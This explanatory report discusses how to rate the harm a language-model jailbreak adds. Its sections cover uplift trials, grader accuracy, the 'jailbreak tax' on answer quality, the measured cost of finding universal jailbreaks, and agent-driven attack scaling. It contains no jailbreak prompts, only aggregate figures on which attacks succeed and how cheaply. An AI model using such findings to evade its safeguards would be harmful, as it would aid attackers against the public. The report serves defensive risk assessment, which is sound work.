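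The exercise tests whether generalists can match specialists when both have the model. A match would suggest that the model supplies much of what specialists know. Because every pair had the model, the exercise doesn't measure how much the model helped anyone, and six pairs are too few to settle whether generalists can match specialists. Anthropic repeated the exercise in September 2026 with a newer model, Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams were which.

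MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1, urges the company to run larger evaluations with human participants and to develop new tests of expert-level help with outside partners. This seems right, because so much currently depends on a few specialists.

The evidence on whether novices or experts gain more is mixed. Novices gained more in RAND's easiest hacking challenge, and doctorate holders gained more in OpenAI's 2024 trial, but neither difference is reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help on scientific tasks to people who knew more. It also saw that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Plausibly, novices gain more when the task is easy or the model does the work itself, and experts gain more when someone has to spot the model's mistakes.

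The word "novice" also covers very different people. Amazon's biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Anthropic described its chemists with doctorates as non-experts for the weapons task. Raters who compare studies should look at what the participants could do rather than rely on the labels.

### Whose uplift should count

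Many thresholds for biological risk focus on novices. Gupta and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks largely require uplift studies to use non-experts. Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new ones.

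CJS puts more weight on experts, as its top score for capability gain shows. Anthropic asks whether the jailbreak unblocks capabilities useful to experts "and not only novices".

The case for concentrating on novices is that lack of skill has stopped most people who might want to cause mass harm. Experts could often cause such harm without the model, so it may help them little, whereas a model that replaces years of training gives novices a dangerous ability they never had. There are also far more novices than experts, though the number who would attack has to be estimated separately.

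The case for concentrating on experts is that they can complete an attack, because they notice when the model is wrong and can do the physical or technical work that follows. Some of them work for governments. When Anthropic explained why it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active chemical or biological weapons programmes, which access to a frontier model could speed up. Help that an expert finds useful is also unlikely to be available elsewhere, because experts already know where to look.

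The choice can reverse the order of two jailbreaks:

| What the jailbreak provides | Threshold based on novices | CJS capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear teaching that makes a beginner as good as a junior professional | Probably crosses it | Below the top score |
| Subtle advice that saves a leading expert months, but that a beginner can't use | Doesn't cross it | Top score, if misuse would be severe |
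| Expert-level work that the model carries out by itself | Crosses it | Top score, if misuse would be severe |

The difference partly reflects the two fields. Beginners at hacking could already download tools that automate known attacks, so teaching them the basics adds little, but no downloadable tool replaces the manual skill that laboratory work requires. The difference matters less as agents improve, because an agent that does expert work for an expert will often do it for a beginner too.

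The added-harm formula doesn't favour either group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak raises the success rate of 1,000 novices from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that of 20 experts from 20% to 40%. Each group produces four extra successful attacks. A rater who considered only novices or only experts would miss half the added harm.

Both effects would be hard to measure, because no trial of realistic size could detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and few developers could recruit enough experts of the right kind. The sensible approach is to estimate uplift for both groups from whatever evidence is available, and to state which group determines the rating. A developer whose scale measures only uplift for experts should also check whether a novice could use the same output, especially if the jailbroken model is an agent.

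### Using a study of a different model

A rater will seldom find a trial of the exact model and task that a jailbreak involves, but a trial of another model can still help if the rater adjusts for the differences.

When a rater applies a trial's uplift figure to a vulnerability, the most important things to match are the task and the way people use the model. A rater can learn little about laboratory work from a trial of written plans, or about agents from a trial of chatbots, as the RAND challenges showed. If the task and type of use don't match, the rater shouldn't use the figure at all.

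If they do match, the rater can compare the two models on tests that both have taken. The study's estimate with AI is a reasonable upper limit if the jailbroken model is clearly weaker than the one in the study, and closer to a lower limit if it's clearly stronger. Anthropic reasons this way about whole models. It said Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier its stronger models had already reached, and it sometimes skips uplift trials for such models because the result is unlikely to change its assessment.

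People can get better results with a newer model. In one uplift trial, virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card. But small gaps in test scores can mislead. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one virology task, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't conclude that Mythos 5 was less capable, because it attributed the lower score to shorter answers that left out details the grading rewarded.

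The rater then has to replace the study's control group with what attackers have now. Suppose somebody jailbreaks a stronger agent than the one in the trial by Yu and colleagues and uses it to break into company networks. The trial's gain of 50 points doesn't by itself justify rating the jailbreak High, because attackers may now have better tools than the control group had. A stronger agent should give at least the same gain over that control group, but its gain over current tools could be smaller.

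However, Yu and colleagues chose their DeepSeek model partly because it seldom refuses security work, so attackers can get its help without a jailbreak. The uplift from a jailbreak therefore starts from the 65% success rate of people with the DeepSeek model, and any jailbreak could add at most 35 points for similar people on a similar network. If the stronger agent would raise success to 80%, the uplift is 15 points, which is Medium on the gang example's scale.

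A jailbreak may make a model's answers worse, so until someone has tested the particular jailbreak, even a study of the affected model with its safeguards off gives only an upper limit on the uplift.

### When no study fits

The laboratory trial took eight weeks to run and six more months to publish, but a developer may have to rate a jailbreak within days. Some trials would also be unethical because they would involve letting volunteers finish building a weapon. When a trial is too slow or unethical, raters have to rely on testing the model on its own, asking experts or using benchmarks.

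Running the model alone is quick and cheap, and it works for tasks that happen entirely on a computer. It realistically represents an attacker who contributes almost nothing, but it can miss what a person adds. Yu and colleagues ran their agent without human help, and it scored 76 points, more than the average person using it. But it never got into the internal network, though most of the people using it did. In some cases, the person had told the agent to leave a target where it was stuck and try another.

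Expert judgement is the main way to measure uplift in physical work. Anthropic gives its reviewers a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few people in the world could provide. The biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Averaging the chemistry scores would hide this disagreement, so raters should publish each score and find out whether the reviewers tried different tasks or used the model differently.

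Groups of experts can also be wrong. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both actual rates were lower, and the AI group's rate was not double the control group's.

Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but a high score doesn't measure uplift. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 0.22. Leading models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks in 2025, when novices in the laboratory trial gained little from using the models. A low score is more informative, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to help much with the work.

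Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) set out a more systematic way to get from benchmarks to uplift in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They break an attack into steps, then ask experts to estimate, with a range, how likely an attacker is to succeed at a step given a model's score on tests such as Cybench and BountyBench. Barrett and colleagues used a panel of human experts for one scenario and experimented with language models as estimators to cover more scenarios. Readers can see the reasoning behind the estimates and easily update them when a new model scores higher. The link between scores and success is still a judgement, so a new trial may be most useful for checking that link at the step where most attackers fail.

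## Testing what a particular jailbreak gives an attacker

To find out how much of a model's ability a reported jailbreak gives an attacker, a rater has to test the jailbreak itself.

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, while still answering harmless ones. Such measures are useful for comparing safeguards, but they don't show the quality of the answers.

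Suppose one jailbreak gets an answer 90% of the time, but only 20% of its answers are correct. A hundred requests produce 18 correct answers and 72 wrong ones. A second jailbreak gets an answer only 30% of the time, but 80% of its answers are correct. A hundred requests then produce 24 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, so the second jailbreak is more useful to an attacker even though it gets answers a third as often.

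How much better the second jailbreak is depends on who is using it. An expert who can check each answer needs about six requests per correct answer with the first jailbreak and about four with the second, a small difference. A novice can't tell which answers are right. If they trust the first answer to each step of a five-step task, the chance that all five are correct is 0.03% with the first jailbreak (0.2⁵) and 33% with the second (0.8⁵). Checking is easier in some fields than others. A hacker can run code to see whether it works, but a mistake in a laboratory procedure may take weeks to show up.

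### How graders score answers

Testers produce far too many answers for experts to read, so they mostly use automated graders. Many early graders counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing graders rated jailbreaks as much more effective than human judges did. Its own grader, StrongREJECT, gives refusals a zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are.

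*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of answers that people had labelled. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best, agreeing with the human labels 92% of the time on one set and 95% on the other. StrongREJECT came second, with 90% and 93%.

A grader can get the overall success rate roughly right and still be wrong about individual answers. The second set contained 73 real successes among 330 answers, or 22%. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench grader, which relies on one overall verdict from a language model, flagged about 85 answers, or 26%, but that only about 55 of those were real successes. A rater who picked one flagged answer as evidence would have had more than a one in three chance of picking one that wasn't a real success.

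Other comparisons found larger errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 labelled responses. A classifier trained for grading caught 97% of the real successes, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. On the same responses, grading with the classifier would overstate the success rate by about 17%, and grading with the worst chat model would give less than a tenth of the true rate. Adding harmless-sounding text around an unchanged harmful answer also reversed each chat model's verdict at least 57% of the time. In tests on small models, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that the reported success rate can depend more on the grader than on the attack. Raters therefore shouldn't compare success rates from different graders, and a person should read a sample of the answers.

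In *SceneJailEval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues try to grade a jailbreak's severity as well as its success. Their grader scores an answer's factual accuracy, practical detail, potential damage and reach, and weights these differently for each kind of harm. The four dimensions come from CVSS and DREAD. Like those schemes, they don't account for what the attacker could get elsewhere, so a detailed answer copied from a textbook could score highly.

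Factual accuracy is also the hardest thing to grade. Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a language model used as a grader may not be able to either.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about maths or biology, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys, counting only the questions it answered:

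Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The number of usable answers is then:

Usable answers = requests × success rate × normal accuracy × (1 − jailbreak tax)

The figures for the first jailbreak above are consistent with a model that normally gets 80% of answers right and loses three quarters of that accuracy when jailbroken (100 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 18).

The jailbreak tax, which is the drop in accuracy a jailbreak causes, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It varied widely even among jailbreaks with similar success rates. Some jailbreaks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

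Newer models lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%, but the loss varied a lot between subjects:

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Average jailbroken accuracy | Jailbreak tax |
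|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| Graduate-level science | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
| Virology | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| DNA cloning problems | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |

Across all the models, accuracy tended to fall more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions that mostly tested recall. This pattern is tentative because there were only five sets of questions.

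These averages are a poor guide to any particular jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, so their figures represent what a skilled attacker would get. Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The most successful one got past them on 92% to 100% of harmful test prompts, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy when it was used. Zhu and colleagues advise against assuming that a jailbreak makes a model less useful unless someone has tested that jailbreak on that model and task.

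Even a large jailbreak tax may leave an attacker with plenty of uplift. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

### One answer or a long task

An attacker who needs a single answer can keep trying until the jailbreak works. With a 90% success rate, two tries are enough 99% of the time. But an agent carrying out a 20-step attack may need the jailbreak to work at every step. If the jailbreak has an independent 90% chance of working at each step and a refusal ends the attempt, the agent finishes 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

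In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it supports harmful processes that take many interactions with the model. A single toxic reply doesn't show that a jailbreak can do this.

Many published figures cover only single attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the figure in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who made fifty independent attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 95% chance against the second, if the developer didn't ban them first.

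Jailbreaks may also reduce accuracy more in long tasks than on question sets. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues applied nine jailbreaks to a biology research agent running on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score with one, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%. The same model lost only 8% to 15% on the question sets. The jailbreak that had done best on the question sets did much worse in the agent test, but Zhu and colleagues think a determined attacker could adapt it, so the 40% average loss does not set a reliable upper limit on what a jailbroken agent can do.

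A loss of that size could still reverse a rating. In the network-hacking example from the previous section, a stronger agent with its safeguards off raised success from 65% to 80%, an uplift of 15 points. If a jailbreak cut the 80% by two fifths, people using it would succeed 48% of the time, less often than the 65% they could already reach with the DeepSeek model.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

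FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak that works reliably. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) built 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known methods. A computer generated 1,000 of them by combining methods at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

FAR.AI tested the candidate jailbreaks using a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. To save money, it started with eight requests per field and dropped any candidate that failed on more than half of them. It tested the rest on 24 new requests, then on all 72. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

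| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A jailbreak may work only on the requests its finder practised with, so the second stage's use of new requests is worth copying. To measure breadth, a rater should choose requests that weren't in the original report, including some from other fields. Most of the random jailbreaks on the leaderboard worked in just one field, while many more of the expert ones worked in three or more.

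FAR.AI's automated graders were strict. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, they counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the successes, including a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the same graders found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But finding none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence that their biology safeguards are strong.

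The dollar figures also depend on the definition of cost. The averages in the table divide FAR.AI's total spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5 in hacking alone, that average is $24. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming the first:

Cost of the first jailbreak ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried

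For Grok 4.5 in hacking, this comes to $206 if the attacker quickly screens out bad candidates and $954 if not. The models rank the same either way. One weakness of any such measure is that it includes the developer's price per query, so a model would look easier to break if its developer halved its prices without changing its safeguards.

The "more than $14,000" figure is a statistical lower bound. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for those two models. It estimates with 95% confidence that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much to find one, if one exists. The method excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses, including the attack that worked best against Anthropic's classifiers in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

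### What the price leaves out

The cost of finding a jailbreak is good evidence of how easy it is to discover, but only until someone shares it. After that, others can get it for free. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also notes that the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

The price is very little help in judging harm, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate or gave attackers any uplift. Timm and colleagues, citing Zhu and colleagues, argue that these missing checks matter less now because the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve. That overstates the finding, since the best model in Zhu and colleagues' study still lost a quarter of its accuracy on cloning problems, and the study covered only Anthropic's models.

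A jailbreak that costs $58 may add no harm, while $14,000 would be a low price for a ransomware gang to pay for one that unlocked hacking skill no other available model had.

A dollar cost also doesn't account for the attacker's skill. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, so the same search would be far cheaper for someone with experience. Davies reports expert time instead. AISI's testers broke every leading model they tried, but the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't much harder to break, and Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards.

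Both measures apply to finding a jailbreak, which can take far more skill than using one. To test how easy a jailbreak is to use, a rater could give the finished jailbreak to someone who has never used one and record how many usable answers they get in an hour.

### MLCommons and the resilience gap

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark compares a model with itself. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced a draft version, which they tested on open-weight models without naming them. The main result is the "resilience gap":

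Resilience gap = share of safe responses normally − share of safe responses under attack

A model that falls from 95% safe to 80% under attack has a gap of 15 points. One that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5, although its responses under attack are unsafe more than twice as often as the first model's. The benchmark therefore also grades models on five levels, from Poor to Excellent.

MLCommons tuned its original safety graders to avoid passing unsafe responses as safe, at the risk of more false alarms, and its jailbreak benchmark takes its graders from these. FAR.AI's graders rarely raise false alarms but miss many successful jailbreaks. The same jailbreak could therefore look more successful on MLCommons' benchmark than on FAR.AI's.

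In February 2026 MLCommons published a method for classifying attacks. MLCommons warned that a grader's average accuracy can hide types of attack it judges poorly, and recommended checking graders separately for each family of attacks. FAR.AI's error rates suggest checking them separately for each subject too, since its graders missed 33% of successes in biology but only 11% in hacking.

Both benchmarks are built to compare models. To rate one jailbreak, a developer can give the same harmless tasks with known answers to the model with its safeguards off, the jailbroken model, and attackers' best alternative. If they solve 80%, 60% and 55% of the tasks respectively, the jailbreak lowers the model's score by 20 points but still gives attackers 5 points more than their best alternative. Harmless tasks may not trigger the safeguards, so the developer also has to measure how often the jailbreak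 works on harmful requests.

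## Estimating scale: number of attackers, remaining obstacles and expected harm

Testing a jailbreak shows how much it helps one attacker. To estimate the added harm, a rater also needs to know how many people will try to use it and how much damage each success will do.

### Working through the formula

Suppose again that 1,000 novices and 20 experts attempt the same kind of attack each year, but a jailbreak now raises the novices' success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% and the experts' from 20% to 30%. The jailbreak adds two successes a year in each group (1,000 × 0.2% and 20 × 10%), although it triples the novices' chances and raises the experts' by only half.

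Suppose a free open-weight model already raises novices' success rate to 0.25% but doesn't help experts. The jailbreak then adds only 0.05 percentage points for novices, or 0.5 successes a year, but it still adds two successes a year among experts.

Which group matters more then depends on the harm per success. The table assumes that novices have the free model:

| Harm per novice success | Harm per expert success | Added by novices | Added by experts |
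|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | $2 million | $25,000 | $4 million |
| $1 million | $200,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |

The second row reflects the usual expectation that experts go after bigger targets. The third could happen if novices release malware they can't control while experts quietly steal data. Novices add more harm than experts only if each novice success does more than four times as much damage as an expert success.

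These calculations assume that everyone attacks once a year, with or without the jailbreak. If the jailbreak saves the experts enough time for each to attack three times a year, they make 60 attempts instead of 20. The 20 attempts they would have made anyway still add two successes, and the 40 extra attempts, which succeed 30% of the time, add 12. Most of the added harm then comes from the extra attempts, which a test of success rates would not measure.

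### Steps that help doesn't reach

An attack usually takes several steps, and failing at any of them can end it. Murray and colleagues therefore multiply together the chances of succeeding at each step once the attacker has reached it. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, and leave out any tactic whose failure wouldn't stop the attack.

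Imagine a ransomware gang that has a 10% chance of getting into a company's network, a 40% chance of then reaching the important systems, and an 80% chance of locking the files before anyone stops it. Its overall chance is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 3.2%. A jailbreak could change that in several ways:

| Effect of the jailbreak | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Locking the files becomes certain | 4% |
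| Getting in becomes certain | 32% |
| The three chances rise to 20%, 60% and 90% | 10.8% |

Flawless file-locking code adds less than one percentage point to the gang's chances, though it might alarm a grader, because the gang could nearly always do that step already. Moderate help with every step more than triples the gang's chances, which is a reason to take jailbroken agents seriously even when no single thing they do is remarkable.

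Some steps in an attack stay hard however good the model's advice is. Someone making a chemical weapon must buy the ingredients without alerting a supplier. They also need practical laboratory skills, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial got little measurable benefit from AI in the laboratory. A hacker who wants to sabotage a power station may find that its control system isn't directly connected to the internet. If only 2% of attackers can get past such an obstacle, the overall success rate cannot exceed 2%, even with perfect help on every other step.

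Money laundering is a different kind of obstacle because it comes after the damage. A gang that shuts down a hospital has done harm even if it can't launder the ransom. Difficulty in laundering money should therefore lower the estimated number of people who try, since fewer criminals will bother with an attack that doesn't pay. Murray and colleagues treat preparation similarly. In some of their models, they assume that it always succeeds and account for attackers who can't manage it by reducing the number of attempts.

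### What each stage costs

A jailbreak can also add harm by reducing the time and money an attack takes, since attackers have limited amounts of both. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of labour and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 Equifax breach. The experts assumed that a Google security expert of average skill would do the work without AI, and the researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year.

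Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total cost. The last column below is a separate calculation based on their average cost shares. It shows how many attacks the current budget for one attack would buy if AI made that stage free.

| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Attacks for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
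| Weaponization (building the malicious code) | 9 | 36% | 1.56 |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19% | 1.24 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing data or doing damage) | 5 | 18% | 1.21 |
| Exploitation (using the flaw to break in) | 4 | 10% | 1.11 |
| Delivery (getting the code to the target) | 4 | 8% | 1.09 |
| Command and control (directing hacked machines) | 3 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 2 | 3% | 1.03 |

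Making weaponization free would less than double the number of attacks, because the attacker would still have to pay for everything else. Making reconnaissance free as well would raise the number to 2.2.

The shares are rough because at most two experts estimated the costs of each attack, and a single case can dominate an average. For example, the SolarWinds attack of 2020 raises the average cost of the "actions on objectives" stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The attacks studied were also some of the most damaging in history, so the costs of ordinary fraud could be distributed quite differently.

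The last column applies only to people who could already carry out the whole attack. Free weaponization might make a first attack possible for a novice who couldn't write the malware at any price.

### SaferAI's nine models

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research group SaferAI, built nine cyberattack models that are the most detailed attempt so far to fill in every term of the formula. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments by phishing to a state agency that steals secrets. Two pairs of models each compare the same kind of attack on small and large victims, to see whether AI lets criminals move up to bigger targets.

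For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated how the number of attackers, their attempts, their chances of success at various steps and the damage would change if the attackers had AI of a given ability. The experts gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasoning and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of ability, a full set was about 50 estimates per expert.

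For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses for each scenario.

With the AI of late 2025, expected losses were above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The modeling produced no clear evidence that ransomware gangs would move from smaller targets to large companies, and the results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

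In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell. According to the simulated experts' answers, the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The answers also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the baseline average. Part of the fall therefore comes from the method and is not evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

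The team compared human and simulated experts on the small-company ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times the simulated one.

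The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it. So experts know least about the terms that determine scale, which are how many people attack, how often they attack, and how much damage they do.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities. They suggest that later risk models multiply the estimated harm by the chance that an attacker can get past the safeguards, which a jailbreak raises. Suppose full access to an AI model would add $100 million a year in losses, and a new jailbreak raises the share of attackers who have access from 20% to 50%. The jailbreak then adds $30 million a year, minus any losses those attackers could have added using other AI models.

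### Are such numbers worth having?

The best argument for putting numbers on expected harm is that they let people see where they disagree, as a published CVSS vector string does. If one rater estimates 1,000 novices and another estimates 50, they know what to investigate. Murray and colleagues make this argument for their own estimates, and add that nuclear power and aviation also moved from verbal to numerical assessments through decades of correction.

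In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that the limits AI companies set for themselves should also be numerical, with the uncertainty stated, so that everyone can tell when a model is nearing one. They criticize many existing limits for depending only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. They recommend Bayesian networks, which SaferAI also used, because these link uncertain quantities so that evidence about one updates the estimates of the others.

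The argument against giving a figure such as $30 million is that it looks like a measurement but is a product of guesses. Suppose each of four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about 9. If they are all in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 81.

Better research would reduce only some of this uncertainty. Attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so even the baseline success rates are uncertain. SaferAI also left new defences out of its models, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

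Rare disasters also make expected harm hard to estimate. If 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million, the average is about $1.1 million, eleven times the typical loss. Someone who has seen only typical attacks will guess far too low. In the small-company ransomware scenario, the average of the human experts' estimates was higher than at least three quarters of the estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount, rather than the average.

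The critics are right about the dollar totals, but comparisons between jailbreaks are more reliable. If two jailbreaks help the same people attack the same targets equally often, the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same for both, so a rater can rank them by success rate alone. This doesn't work when one jailbreak helps novices and the other helps experts, because both quantities then differ.

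Ranges can be useful even when they're very wide. In the first example, before the free model appeared, a cautious rater might estimate that 300 to 3,000 novices try and gain 0.05 to 0.4 percentage points each, which gives between 0.15 and 12 extra successes a year. If 10 to 40 experts gain 5 to 15 points each, they add between 0.5 and 6. The rater can't tell which group matters more, but can reasonably rule out hundreds of extra successes. Publishing only the central estimate of two for each group would hide both facts.

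### More attacks, but not new ones

A rating based only on new abilities could miss a change in scale like the one Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in autumn 2026. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally written for authorised security testing that lets AI agents carry out attacks. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. But the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers.

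Harm can grow without any new ability. Suppose a gang makes 10 attacks a year by hand and succeeds in 20% of them, or two. With agents it makes 200 attacks a year, but the agents are clumsier and succeed in only 10% of them, or 20. The gang now has ten times as many successes, but a rater who looked only at the success rate, which halved, would conclude that the agents had made the gang worse at hacking.

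Lower costs also change who is worth attacking. If an attack takes $2,000 of a criminal's time and pays $10,000 when it works, it makes money only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. If an AI agent can run the same attack for $5, it breaks even with one success in 2,000 attempts. Small firms that weren't worth a week of a criminal's time then become worth attacking.

SaferAI's models did not predict this very well. The number of attempts per attacker was not the biggest contributor to the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios, partly because the simulated experts thought fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. There was already some evidence to the contrary. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month.

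The NCSC's evidence of a rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't establish a rise in attacks overall, because some attackers may simply have switched tools. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation. The announcement of a marked rise came three weeks later. By December some security companies were turning away clients because they couldn't keep up, though *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) notes that not everyone in the industry agreed about the strain. Together these reports make a real increase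 in attacks likely, but they don't give its size.

They also don't show that jailbreaks caused it. The NCSC mainly blames the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Better safeguards on a hosted model wouldn't affect attackers who use open models, but they might hinder those who buy resold access, who still have to get past the developer's classifiers.

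Company safety thresholds could also miss this kind of harm. In Jackson and colleagues' comparison, Amazon's critical threshold for hacking required a model to help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities, so help with exploiting familiar weaknesses at scale would not meet it. OpenAI's "High" threshold covered models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, but only if they found and exploited vulnerabilities automatically or ran whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The NCSC believes good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it saw, so many of the autumn's victims may not have qualified as hardened.

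A rater can deal with this by estimating attempts separately from success rates. For a jailbroken agent, that means recording how long each attack takes, what it costs and how much human attention it needs. The rater also has to consider what would limit the number of attempts. The frameworks the NCSC described are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, but the agency warns that later ones may be stealthier. If stealth brought the gang's success rate back up to 20%, 40 of its 200 attacks would succeed.

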